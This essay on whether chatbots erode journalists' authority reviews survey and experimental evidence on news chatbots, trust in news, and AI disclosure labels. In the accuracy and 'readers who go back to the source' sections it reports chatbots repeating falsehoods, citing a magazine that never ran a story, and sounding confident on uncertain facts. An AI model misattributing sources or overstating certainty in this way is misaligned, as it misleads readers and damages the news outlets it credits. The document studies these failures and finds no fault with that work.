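Journalists have long shared the delivery of news with others. Interpreting news is closer to the expertise they claim, so chatbots that do it challenge their authority more. Chatbots that judge news sources challenge it most, because in Abbott's theory an occupation that controls a kind of work also controls how people judge that work.

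### How many people use chatbots for news

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual *Digital News Report*, found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 per cent of respondents in a year. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news. Use was highest in the youngest age group (17 per cent, against 5 per cent in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely. Most users therefore seem to use chatbots alongside other sources.

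The chapter's figures are easy to misread because they are percentages of different groups.

| Finding | Who the percentage refers to |
|---|---|
| 10% use chatbots for news weekly | All respondents |
| 33% ask chatbots to assess a news source | People who use chatbots for news, in 45 markets |
| 44% trust news from chatbots | Chatbot users (the figure for non-users is 17%) |
| 4% always or often click through to the original source | All respondents in 27 markets, including people who never use chatbots for news |

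If a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news and a third of those users ask a chatbot to assess a source, about 3 per cent of all respondents do so. Trust in news from chatbots is 44 per cent among users and 17 per cent among other respondents. The overall figure is therefore 0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17, or about 20 per cent, and mostly reflects the opinions of people who do not use chatbots for news. The higher trust among users does not show that using a chatbot makes people trust it, since people who distrust chatbots may avoid them.

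Only 9 per cent of respondents in those 27 markets use chatbots for news, so the 4 per cent who say they always or often click through from them are roughly four in ten users. The 4 per cent looks worse for publishers than the 19 per cent for search and 17 per cent for social media, but those are also shares of all respondents. A fair comparison would divide the search figure by the share of people who search for news, which is much larger than the share who use chatbots for it. People may also overstate how often they click. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), a comment article in the trade magazine Press Gazette, gives a lower figure of one in four ChatGPT users.

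Publishers' income depends on total visits. Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*. People probably don't use standalone chatbots for news enough to explain a fall that large, but Google also places AI summaries above many search results.

AI summaries in search results may also explain why some surveys find many more people using AI for news. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that a survey by the British regulator Ofcom found a much higher figure than the Reuters Institute's, although the BBC still dominated. Someone who reads an AI summary above her search results might tell one pollster that she gets news through AI and another that she never uses a chatbot for news.

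### Whether convenience amounts to authority

Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September 2026 for *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. In the six countries with earlier data, 9 per cent used AI for news, up from 6 per cent in 2025 and 3 per cent in 2024. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that 64 per cent chose faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI and 56 per cent chose being able to interact with it in ordinary language, but only 21 per cent said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources.

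In the *Digital News Report*, 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news said they wanted more depth or explanation, while 39 per cent found them faster. The most common use was asking a follow-up question. Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot can look for an answer to a reader's own question, such as whether her daughter's Tuesday swimming lesson will move to another pool.

People who use chatbots for convenience can still grant them authority, because authority in Carlson's sense depends on whether people accept an account, whatever their reason for seeking it. Many people once bought newspapers for the football results and still believed the front page. If the resident asks a chatbot because it is quick, and then starts looking for another pool, she has accepted its account much as she would have accepted the newspaper's. In the nine-country survey, 72 per cent of people who used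 AI for news trusted the answers, compared with 44 per cent in the *Digital News Report*. The difference may arise because people find it easier to trust the answers they received than to trust chatbots as a source of news in general.

A better test is which source the resident believes when the chatbot and the newspaper disagree. If she believes the newspaper, she has been using the chatbot as a convenient source but not as the final authority. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that many people described AI answers in search as a first pass before checking other sources, especially on health or politics. Researchers could test whether people behave this way by showing them conflicting accounts from a chatbot and a newspaper they know, and asking them to bet on which is right.

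People may trust chatbots partly because they trust the newspapers that chatbots cite. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) makes this argument from a survey. The finding is convenient for publishers, but plausible. If a resident believes an answer because it credits the local paper, the paper still has authority with her even though she never opened it. But she is relying on the chatbot to credit the right paper with the right facts, and in 2025 chatbots often failed to do that.

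### How accurate the answers are

One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to the reporting.

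They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by problems with accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. After Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each still named him when asked who the pope was, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

The 45 per cent figure, often taken for an error rate, also counts true answers that lacked a proper source. Gemini raised it, with significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24 per cent. The raters worked for broadcasters that compete with chatbots, and they did not rate human-written summaries for comparison. Even so, they found significant inaccuracies in a fifth of answers, which would be a poor record for any newsroom.

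The assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent in mid-2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results, so evidence about newer models has to come from elsewhere.

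Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they took new articles from six BBC services in different languages and used a model to write multiple-choice questions about details in them, such as the number of detainees moved from Syria to Iraq. On the 2,100 questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6 per cent, Grok 4 95.0 and GPT-5 85.0. Earlier systems had scored about 70 to 80 per cent on comparable tests.

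These scores do not show that the EBU's 45 per cent has fallen to 5. Picking one of five options is easier than answering an open question, and when the researchers removed the options, the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13 per cent. The BBC is also unusually easy to find online. Average accuracy on Hindi questions was only 79 per cent, and the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

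More than 70 per cent of the errors arose because a model found the wrong page or no relevant page. When it found the right page, it nearly always extracted the right answer. The models did much worse when a question contained a subtle mistake, such as a misremembered detail of a story. Models that scored 88 to 96 per cent on questions without mistakes scored 19 to 70 per cent on these, and the weakest model accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time.

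NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots on falsehoods already in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Over that year the chatbots stopped declining to answer, which NewsGuard thought made them less accurate. In January 2026 the rate for 11 chatbots was above 28 per cent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The claims change from one test to the next, so small changes in the rate mean little, and the tests cover hard cases that most people rarely ask about.

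NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use. In July 2026, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, though Google's did much better than Bing's.

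By 2026, the better chatbots could accurately report what a news article said. They still had more trouble finding the right article, especially in languages other than English or when few outlets had covered the story, as with the German food plant's groundwater permit in Yu and colleagues' tests. A chatbot may therefore substitute well for a well-known outlet's report of yesterday's summit but poorly for the work of the only reporter who covers the town council.

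### Chatbots as judges of sources

Checking whether to believe a source is one of the more common uses of chatbots in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there have good reason to want an outside opinion. A newspaper is badly placed to give one because readers may suspect it of favouring itself and its allies.

Chatbots can judge news well. When researchers asked about a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A local reporter might have noticed this too, but few readers could have asked one. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports that GPT-5 tended to cite more credible pages when it reasoned before answering. Mike Caulfield,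 an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer.

Chatbots judge sources partly by what other sources have published, which a government can influence. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. People in these countries have the most reason to want an independent judge of their news, but the chatbots they use may have been trained on the press they distrust.

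Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots cited noticeably different sets of websites when asked about the same events. In Hungary, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) tests which sources ten AI systems show people who ask about news and politics. The choice of sources affects the standing of news organisations even when nobody asks a chatbot to judge them, because people who rely on chatbots' answers will not see outlets the chatbots never cite.

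People may also lose the habit of judging for themselves. The MIT Media Lab had 67 people assess news items, some of them fake, in three sessions over four weeks, first alone and then with a chatbot's help. Conner-Simons reports in *Your brain on AI* that the chatbot initially made them 21 per cent more accurate. But by the fourth week they were 15 per cent worse without it than at the start, and about a quarter thought they had improved. The study was small, and people might recover the skill with practice. If the result holds up, a chatbot's verdicts would gain influence simply because its users had become less able to question them.

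### Dependence on reporters

Publishers often reply that chatbots cannot replace journalists because they depend on journalists' work. Chatbots do depend on that work. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The questions were about events that happened after the models finished training, so without somebody's report a model could only infer what was likely.

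A chatbot can tell a resident how each councillor voted without using the newspaper's report, because the council publishes its minutes and streams its meetings. A newspaper that mainly repeats public documents is therefore easy to bypass. This is harder when a reporter spots a newsworthy school meals contract or hears from an engineer at a chemical plant, because nobody would know what to ask a chatbot until she published.

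Reporters can lose their standing with readers even when their work is indispensable. For generations, people read foreign news in their local paper by agency reporters they had never heard of, and believed it because they trusted the paper. Chatbots could put newspapers in the agencies' position, supplying facts while AI companies have the relationship with readers. The agencies survived because newspapers paid them. AI companies pay some publishers for licences, but most small newspapers have little bargaining power.

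The Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”* argues that chatbots will take income away from the institutions they draw on, making reliable facts harder to find. This could happen even if readers still respect journalists. The prediction also implies that chatbots' reliance on journalism protects journalists less than it seems to. If the local paper closes, a chatbot will still answer questions about the council using press releases, and residents may not notice what is missing.

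### Who answers for the errors

A newspaper that misreports a vote can print a correction that the same readers may see, and the councillor it misrepresented knows whom to sue. A chatbot's mistake usually appears in a private conversation. After NPR shared failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for those searches, and Google said some of its answers had already been updated. These changes help people who search later, but those who already read a wrong answer are not told about the error. Microsoft also said it encourages users to check the sources for accuracy, which leaves much of the error-checking to them.

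Audiences can blame news organisations for chatbots' mistakes. The EBU cites BBC research in which 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. In the EBU's own test, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and it repeated a joke from a satirical programme on Radio France as if it were the broadcaster's reporting. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation only after a man's exoneration, although the BBC article it cited gave the correct order. A BBC journalist thought the mistake was unfair enough to the police to lead to an editorial complaint.

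Chatbots have taken over some editorial decision rights, because they determine which facts a user sees and in what order. Their warrant comes largely from the reports they cite. Of the three parts of editorial authority, responsibility has moved least. AI companies revise faulty answers but do not stand behind each one as a newspaper stands behind a story, and the public divides the blame between them and the news organisations. Readers need bylines and editorial principles to know whom to hold to account, but Luis Jiménez of the EBU complained in July 2026 that AI companies make these "invisible to audiences".

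### Readers who go back to the source

Chatbots probably help people understand the news. Someone who has missed six months of a trade dispute can ask what a tariff is without embarrassment, and ask again if the first explanation is too hard. A third of people who use chatbots for news do so partly to translate it into their preferred language. In an example from Caulfield, only a Turkish source had debunked a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot found that source and summarised it for him in English. An English search might never have found it. Use of chatbots for news is higher than average on the far left (16 per cent) and the far right (15 per cent). According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas attributes this to these groups' greater interest in news, though the figures alone might suggest that people turn to chatbots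 to confirm what they already believe.

Chatbots may also send doubtful readers to journalists. Among people who click through from a chatbot to a news source, 51 per cent do so because they want more detail, compared with 59 per cent of those who click through from search and 60 per cent from social media. Chatbot users are more likely than search or social media users to click because they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against a newspaper treats the newspaper as the better authority. This is the best evidence in these surveys that chatbots have not simply replaced journalists, though it comes only from people who click and relies on their self-reported reasons.

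It also depends on readers having doubts. In the EBU's test, assistants declined to answer only 0.5 per cent of questions, and the journalists who rated them complained that they sounded confident even where the facts were uncertain. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the assistant attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did it warn that it could find no official confirmation.

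## Institutional trust: relying on news organisations without checking them

A resident who doubts a chatbot's account of the pool closure may check it against the local newspaper, but she probably won't check the newspaper's account by asking to see the reporter's notes. Institutional trust is this willingness to rely on an organisation or system without checking the people in it. Reporters have no licence to show her, so they depend heavily on the trust she places in their employer.

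### Acting without full knowledge

In his book *Trust*, first published in 1968, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust lets people act without full knowledge. If the resident verified every report before using it, she would have no time left to find another pool. Trusting the newspaper lets her ignore most of the ways the report could be wrong, such as a miscounted vote or a source who lied. She also takes a risk, because her evidence does not guarantee that the report is right.

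Much of this trust is in systems. People accept banknotes without knowing anyone at the central bank. Luhmann thought trust in a system includes trust in its internal controls, so a newspaper's readers assume somebody there would have caught an obvious mistake. When the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a list of invented books, readers learned that nobody at the newspaper had looked at it.

In a later essay, Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence, which people have when they don't consider any alternative. A resident with one local newspaper in 1985 may have had confidence in it rather than trust. Today she can choose between the newspaper, a social media feed and a chatbot, and she may blame herself if she chooses badly. Generative AI may therefore move people from confidence to trust, even if they rely on the news as much as before.

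In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote about reliance on *expert systems*, the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise much of daily life. People climb stairs, for example, without knowing how the builder calculated the load. They renew or lose this trust at what Giddens called access points, where they meet someone who represents the system. Nervous airline passengers, for instance, feel safer if the cabin crew look calm.

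A local newspaper's access points include the reporter in the public gallery, the photographer at the school fair and whoever answers when a reader phones to complain. If the paper replaces the reporter with a transcript of the meeting, its report may be just as accurate, but residents have one fewer chance to see for themselves that somebody from the paper does the work.

Giddens's theory also explains how trust can be misplaced, since a calm crew can reassure passengers on a badly maintained aircraft. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes trust from *trustworthiness*, which means deserving reliance. She judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability in the task at hand. People may distrust a newspaper that has all three qualities or trust one that has none.

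O'Neill therefore thinks that more trust is the wrong aim. People should trust the trustworthy and no one else, so if a newspaper stops checking its drafts, it would be an improvement for people to trust it less. She also objects to asking people how much they trust a whole profession. She says she might trust a particular schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

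### What people trust journalists to do

The German communication researchers Matthias Kohring and Jörg Matthes took a similar view of the news. In *Trust in News Media* (2007) they argued that people who trust journalists rely on them to select information, because nobody can follow everything that happens. Kohring and Matthes developed a questionnaire and tested it statistically on survey data. They found that trust in news media had four related parts:

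- **Selection of topics**: journalists give attention to the subjects that deserve it.
- **Selection of facts**: their reports include the information people need to understand a subject.
- **Accuracy**: what they report is correct.
- **Assessment**: their judgments and comments are sound.

A newsroom's use of AI can affect all four parts. A model that drafts a council report selects topics when it leads with the pool and leaves out the school meals contract. A model that shortens an article for younger readers selects facts. The *Sun-Times* book list was a failure of accuracy. If a model writes the sentence explaining what the vote means for the council's budget, it provides the assessment.

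Readers are much more likely to notice that a newspaper has mentioned a book that does not exist than that it has failed to report a contract. AI scandals will therefore probably damage trust in accuracy first, and readers may keep trusting a newspaper's choice of topics after its editors have stopped making that choice.

Most large polls use a single question, so they cannot measure this difference. The *Digital News Report* asks people whether they can trust most news most of the time. Gallup asks Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly", which combines three of Kohring and Matthes's parts. Someone who thinks reports are accurate but incomplete can give only one answer.

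### How much people trust the news

In the *Digital News Report 2026*, 37 per cent of respondents across 48 markets said they trusted the news. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* describes this as the lowest level since the series began in 2015, with falls in 29 markets. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), a summary by an association of investigative journalists, reports a drop of three percentage points since 2025.

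Trust in the media has recently risen in the United States. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, reports Gallup's finding that a third of Americans trusted the media in September 2026, up slightly from a record low the year before. The share rose from 28 per cent (Gallup, *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*, 2025) to 33 per cent (Fischer, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, 2026). The Pew Research Center found a similar rise. The share of adults with a lot of trust or some trust in information from national news organisations grew from 56 to 62 per cent in a year (Eddy, *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*, 2026).

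Pollsters who ask Americans different questions in the same year get very different levels of trust.

| Survey and question | 2026 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: a lot of trust or some trust in information from national news organisations | 62% | 76% in 2016, 56% in 2025 |
| Gallup: a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio | 33% | 68–72% in the 1970s, 28% in 2025 |
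| Gallup (2026): a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers | 17% | |

Pew's 62 per cent includes people who answered "some trust", whereas Gallup's 17 per cent excludes those who answered "some" confidence. People can therefore cite one figure to argue that Americans have abandoned the press and the other to argue that they haven't. Comparing answers to one question over time is more informative, though Pew has changed its wording over the years.

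Surveys can differ even on whether trust in news is rising or falling. The *Digital News Report*, published months before the September polls, found that trust in the United States had fallen by five points since its previous edition.

### What lowered trust before generative AI

Americans lost most of their trust in the media long before ChatGPT. Gallup recorded trust at 68 to 72 per cent in the 1970s, 53 per cent in 1997 and 44 per cent in 2004. It was 32 per cent in 2016, according to Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*. It recovered to 45 per cent in 2018, then fell again. In 2026 it was 33 per cent, one point higher than in 2016, so Gallup's measure shows no net loss of trust over the decade in which generative AI emerged.

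Party politics explains some of the movement. Between 2025 and 2026, Fischer reports, trust rose from 8 to 22 per cent among Republicans and slipped from 51 to 50 per cent among Democrats. Newsrooms' use of software seems unlikely to explain a rise among Republicans alone. Pew, however, found modest rises among supporters of both parties. Americans' trust in information from federal agencies changed even more after the presidency changed hands. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. That survey question was about government, but the results show how readily people judge information by who they think controls it.

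In 26 countries covered by the *Digital News Report*, 70 per cent of respondents said that media owners had undue influence over the news, and 70 per cent said the same of governments and politicians. These opinions suggest that a newspaper will not win back many doubters just by promising that a person checks its AI drafts, because the doubters may suspect that person too. They do not prove that interference caused the fall in trust, since people who already distrust the news may assume that somebody is interfering.

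Trust in news in the Philippines fell from 38 to 28 per cent in a single year. VERA Files (2026), a Filipino fact-checking organisation, links the fall to deep political divisions and sustained attacks on the media. It also mentions a shift towards social media, video creators and AI tools, so AI may have played some part.

Average trust in news can fall as people move from newspapers to search engines, social media and AI answers, even if nobody changes their mind about a newspaper. GIJN reports that 32 per cent of people trust news they find through search engines and 22 per cent trust news on social media, and the figure for AI answers is about as low. Someone who moves from a newspaper they trust to a feed they don't may report less trust in "the news" while trusting the newspaper as much as before. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, says people still largely trust the news providers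 they know best.

Distrust also extends beyond the news. In June 2026, Gallup found that only 17 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, the same as for newspapers, and 9 per cent had that much confidence in Congress. But 67 per cent were that confident in small business and 61 per cent in the military, so Americans have not become suspicious of every institution.

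These explanations overlap, and nobody has worked out how much of the decline each accounts for. They support the premise that public scepticism has weakened the backing news organisations can give their reporters, at least over several decades, but offer little evidence that generative AI caused this weakening.

### What audiences accept from AI

AI could still reduce trust in news organisations if people dislike how newsrooms use it. In June and July 2025, the Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries on how comfortable they would be with news made in different ways.

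| How the news is made | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% |
| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Entirely by AI | 12% |

Adding human oversight to AI-made news raises comfort by only 9 points, while having a journalist lead with help from AI raises it by another 22. Newsrooms mostly offer human review as a safeguard, but audiences seem to care more about whether a journalist leads the work. More than a third of people did not say they were comfortable even with entirely human-made news, so some of their unease is about news in general.

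Comfort also varies by task. In the same survey, 55 per cent were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, and 53 per cent with AI translating. Only 30 per cent were comfortable with AI rewriting a story for different audiences, 26 per cent with it creating a realistic image where no photograph exists, and 19 per cent with the use of an artificial presenter or author.

Journalists drew a similar line between form and meaning in Yu and colleagues' interviews, though audiences are more cautious about rewriting. But respondents were judging short descriptions of tasks, and most did not regularly see AI features on news sites. A reader who dislikes the idea of machine translation might not mind a good translation.

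Respondents expected AI to benefit publishers more than readers. Those who thought it would make news cheaper to produce outnumbered those who thought the opposite by 39 percentage points. But those who thought it would make news less trustworthy outnumbered those who thought it would make news more trustworthy by 19 points.

People also have doubts about the controls that Luhmann thought trust depended on. Only 33 per cent believed that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, from 25 per cent in Britain to 44 per cent in Argentina. The figure was 57 per cent among people who strongly trusted the news and 19 per cent among those who strongly distrusted it. Few respondents can have seen an editor check anything, so their answers probably reflect how much they already trusted the news. If so, a newsroom that improves its checking will struggle to convince the people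 who trust it least that it has done so.

According to Simon, the institute's 2026 survey of nine countries found that these attitudes had persisted, although many more people were using AI themselves. This suggests that people who are happy to ask a chatbot for advice still want something different from a newspaper.

### Whether fakes spread distrust or make verified news more valuable

Generative AI could also affect trust in newspapers that never use it. If anyone can produce a convincing photograph of the pool with its roof fallen in, a resident may begin to doubt genuine photographs too, including those in the newspaper, and this distrust could spread to all news. Or she may need the newspaper more, because she can no longer judge a photograph by looking at it and wants somebody to have checked it.

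*Echoes of Doubt* (2025), an experiment by researchers in Amsterdam, supports the prediction that distrust will spread. It tested lessons meant to help people cope with AI-generated disinformation, and found that information about generative AI made them less likely to believe news. The study distinguishes *truth discrimination*, the ability to tell genuine news from false, from *deception bias*, the tendency to think that online news is false. A reader who rejects every story will never believe a false one, but will also miss real news.

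The most useful evidence on both predictions comes from a field experiment on readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Campante, Durante and colleagues ran the experiment with the newspaper and reported it in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025). Campante and colleagues (2026) presented fuller results the following July.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers by email, and 1 per cent of visitors to its website by pop-up, to take a short quiz. The 17,199 people who took it were nearly all subscribers, and about half were 60 or older. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify any that AI had generated. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken.

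Everyone then answered questions about misinformation and their trust in various outlets. For about 6,000 people, the researchers could also link the answers to later visits and subscriptions, which matters because people often misreport their own habits. The study's public registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), lists browsing and subscriptions among the outcomes the team planned to track.

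The AI quiz was very hard. People got 28 per cent of the answers right, when guessing among the four options would have produced 25 per cent. It had these effects, compared with the control quiz:

- **Concern about misinformation** rose by 0.3 standard deviations, a moderate change relative to how much people's answers usually vary.
- **Trust** fell slightly for every outlet and platform in the survey. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about 0.02 points from 2.9 on a scale that runs up to 3. Trust in the tabloid *Bild* fell by 0.05 points from 0.8.
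- **Visits** to the newspaper's website rose by about 2.5 per cent over the next three days. The effect then faded, and after the first five days it was too small to distinguish from chance.
- **Subscriptions** lasted longer. After five months, about 2.9 per cent of the people who took the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4.1 per cent of the control group.

There was no effect on how much people said they would pay for news.

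Campante and colleagues explain how people could trust a newspaper less yet use it more. In their model, readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can filter out some of them. Suppose that before AI the newspaper is wrong about 2 stories in 100 and a social media feed about 10, and that fakes raise these numbers to 3 and 20. A sensible reader now trusts the newspaper a little less but has more reason to choose it over the feed.

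The experiment therefore gives some support to both predictions. Distrust spread to the newspaper, but only slightly, and a second survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on trust or concern. Readers also behaved as if the newspaper had become more valuable, but this result rests on a difference in cancellations of only roughly 37 subscribers out of about 6,000.

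The extra visits also came from people who already read the newspaper a lot, while light readers visited no more than before. The experiment shows how a respected newspaper might keep its subscribers when they worry about fakes, but not what happens to people who trust no newspaper, who matter most to the claim that journalists are losing authority. It also used a quiz about pictures the newspaper had sent, which is a gentler experience than falling for a fake on one's own.

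Campante and colleagues estimate that the improvement in retention would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. This gives publishers an incentive to keep reminding readers how easily AI could fool them, since the reminders may help retain subscribers. But in the experiment, the same reminder lowered trust in the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, which gained nothing from the newspaper's subscriptions.

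Outside the experiment, there is little sign that people are rushing to verified news. The *Digital News Report 2026* found that social media and video networks had overtaken both television and news organisations' own sites as sources of news worldwide. There is also little sign of growing confusion. AP-NORC found that 37 per cent of Americans think it is easy to know whether information is true, almost unchanged since 2024, while daily use of chatbots nearly doubled.

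Established outlets still have a relative advantage. Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks*, point out that traditional media ranked above other sources, including governments and social media, in the same AP-NORC survey. The highest score, for public television and radio, was only 27 per cent. If authority depends on whose account people prefer when they have to choose, an outlet can have authority with a low score as long as every rival's is lower.

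### Emily Bell's objection

In *The Trust Trap*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in December 2026, Emily Bell calls trust one of the most unreliable metrics for judging the quality of journalism. Bell, who directs a centre for digital journalism at Columbia University, argues that trust follows feelings rather than facts and attaches more easily to people than to institutions. When a populist government mocks a legitimate news outlet, the public trusts the outlet less, however good its reporting is.

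Bell also thinks that the industry has wasted money trying to rebuild trust. After the 2016 election, philanthropists and technology companies paid for programmes to do this, but trust in the news mostly kept falling. Her objection fits polling in which American Republicans' trust in the media nearly tripled in a single year, a rise too large for better reporting to explain.

Low trust can serve as an excuse for making an institution worse. An earlier essay also titled *The Trust Trap* (Moynihan, 2026) describes how Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*, stopped the newspaper from endorsing a presidential candidate in 2024 and justified the decision by citing Gallup's figures on trust in the media. Moynihan argues that leaders who complain most about distrust usually have no credible plan to reduce it, and use it to take control.

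Bell is right that trust does not measure quality. O'Neill's distinction supports this, since a newspaper can be trustworthy without being trusted. But journalists' authority differs from the quality of their work. On Carlson's account, journalists have authority only where people accept what journalists report, so anyone asking whether they still have it cannot ignore the audience, however unfair the audience is.

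General questions about "the media" are a poor way to study whether people accept news without checking it. In the German experiment, people reported slightly less trust in their newspaper and then kept their subscriptions longer. A poll alone would have suggested that the newspaper's position with its readers was weakening.

Newsrooms that pursue trust for its own sake may also be tempted to please their readers. A newspaper that shows that a popular mayor has been taking bribes will probably lose the trust of his supporters, but it should publish the story anyway. It does not need to convince all of them, but if the prosecutor, the other councillors and most voters also dismiss the report, the mayor will stay in office despite the evidence.

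## Disclosure: what telling audiences about AI does to trust

Disclosure means telling audiences, usually with a label, that a newsroom used AI to make a news item. It creates what researchers call the disclosure dilemma, because audiences say they want to know about AI use but penalise outlets that disclose it. Suppose a local newspaper uses software to translate its report on the swimming pool into Spanish, and a bilingual editor checks the result. If the paper discloses this, some readers may trust the translation less. A rival that uses the same software without saying so avoids that loss of trust unless its readers find out.

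Newsrooms can disclose different things:

- **A label** tells readers that AI took part, as in "AI-generated".
- **An explanation of process** tells them what the software did and what people did, for instance that an editor compared the translation with the English original.
- **A named person who takes responsibility** gives them somebody to complain to if the article is wrong.

An explanation of how AI was used gives readers some reason to believe the article, and a name shows them who is responsible for it. Most experiments have tested a bare label, which does neither.

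### What happened when researchers added a label

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon recruited 1,483 Americans online and gave each a news story written by an AI system. Each story covered the *Barbie* film, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, and all appeared under the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. The researchers randomly varied whether a story was labeled as AI-generated and whether it ended with links to the articles the software had drawn on.

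On a scale from 0 to 10, people who saw no label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.9 on average, and people who saw one rated it at 5.5. The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but statistically significant. The label had no detectable effect on how accurate or fair people thought the story was.

More than 80 per cent of the participants nevertheless said that news organisations should tell audiences when they use AI, including 84 per cent of those who had just seen the label. Most of those who wanted disclosure also wanted a note explaining how the newsroom had used AI.

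The list of sources largely cancelled the loss of trust caused by the AI label. It did not measurably raise trust across the whole sample, so it seems to offset the label's effect rather than increase trust in general. The list showed readers where the facts came from, but not whether anyone had checked that the software reported them correctly.

The loss of trust was greatest among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. People who did not trust the news at all rated the outlet about the same with or without a label. A newspaper that discloses its use of AI is therefore most likely to disappoint its best readers. But the participants knew nothing about Intelligent Press except what was on the page, and a label might matter less to someone who has read the same newspaper for twenty years.

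Longoni and colleagues found a larger effect in two experiments with more than 4,000 people, run in 2022 before ChatGPT was released. According to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found a similar result among 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people think headlines were less accurate and want to share them less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". One reason they identified was that people assumed AI had written the headline entirely, with no human supervision. Toff and Simon's readers did not rate labelled articles as less accurate, perhaps because they judged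 a whole article and not just a headline.

### Whether the effect is real

Two reviews of this research published in 2026 seem to disagree. Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effect sizes from 31 studies and found a small but statistically significant penalty for news with an AI label, for both the message and its source. Licenji and Hoxha reviewed 47 studies in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* and found no consistent penalty, since most of the results they could extract showed no difference between AI and human attribution.

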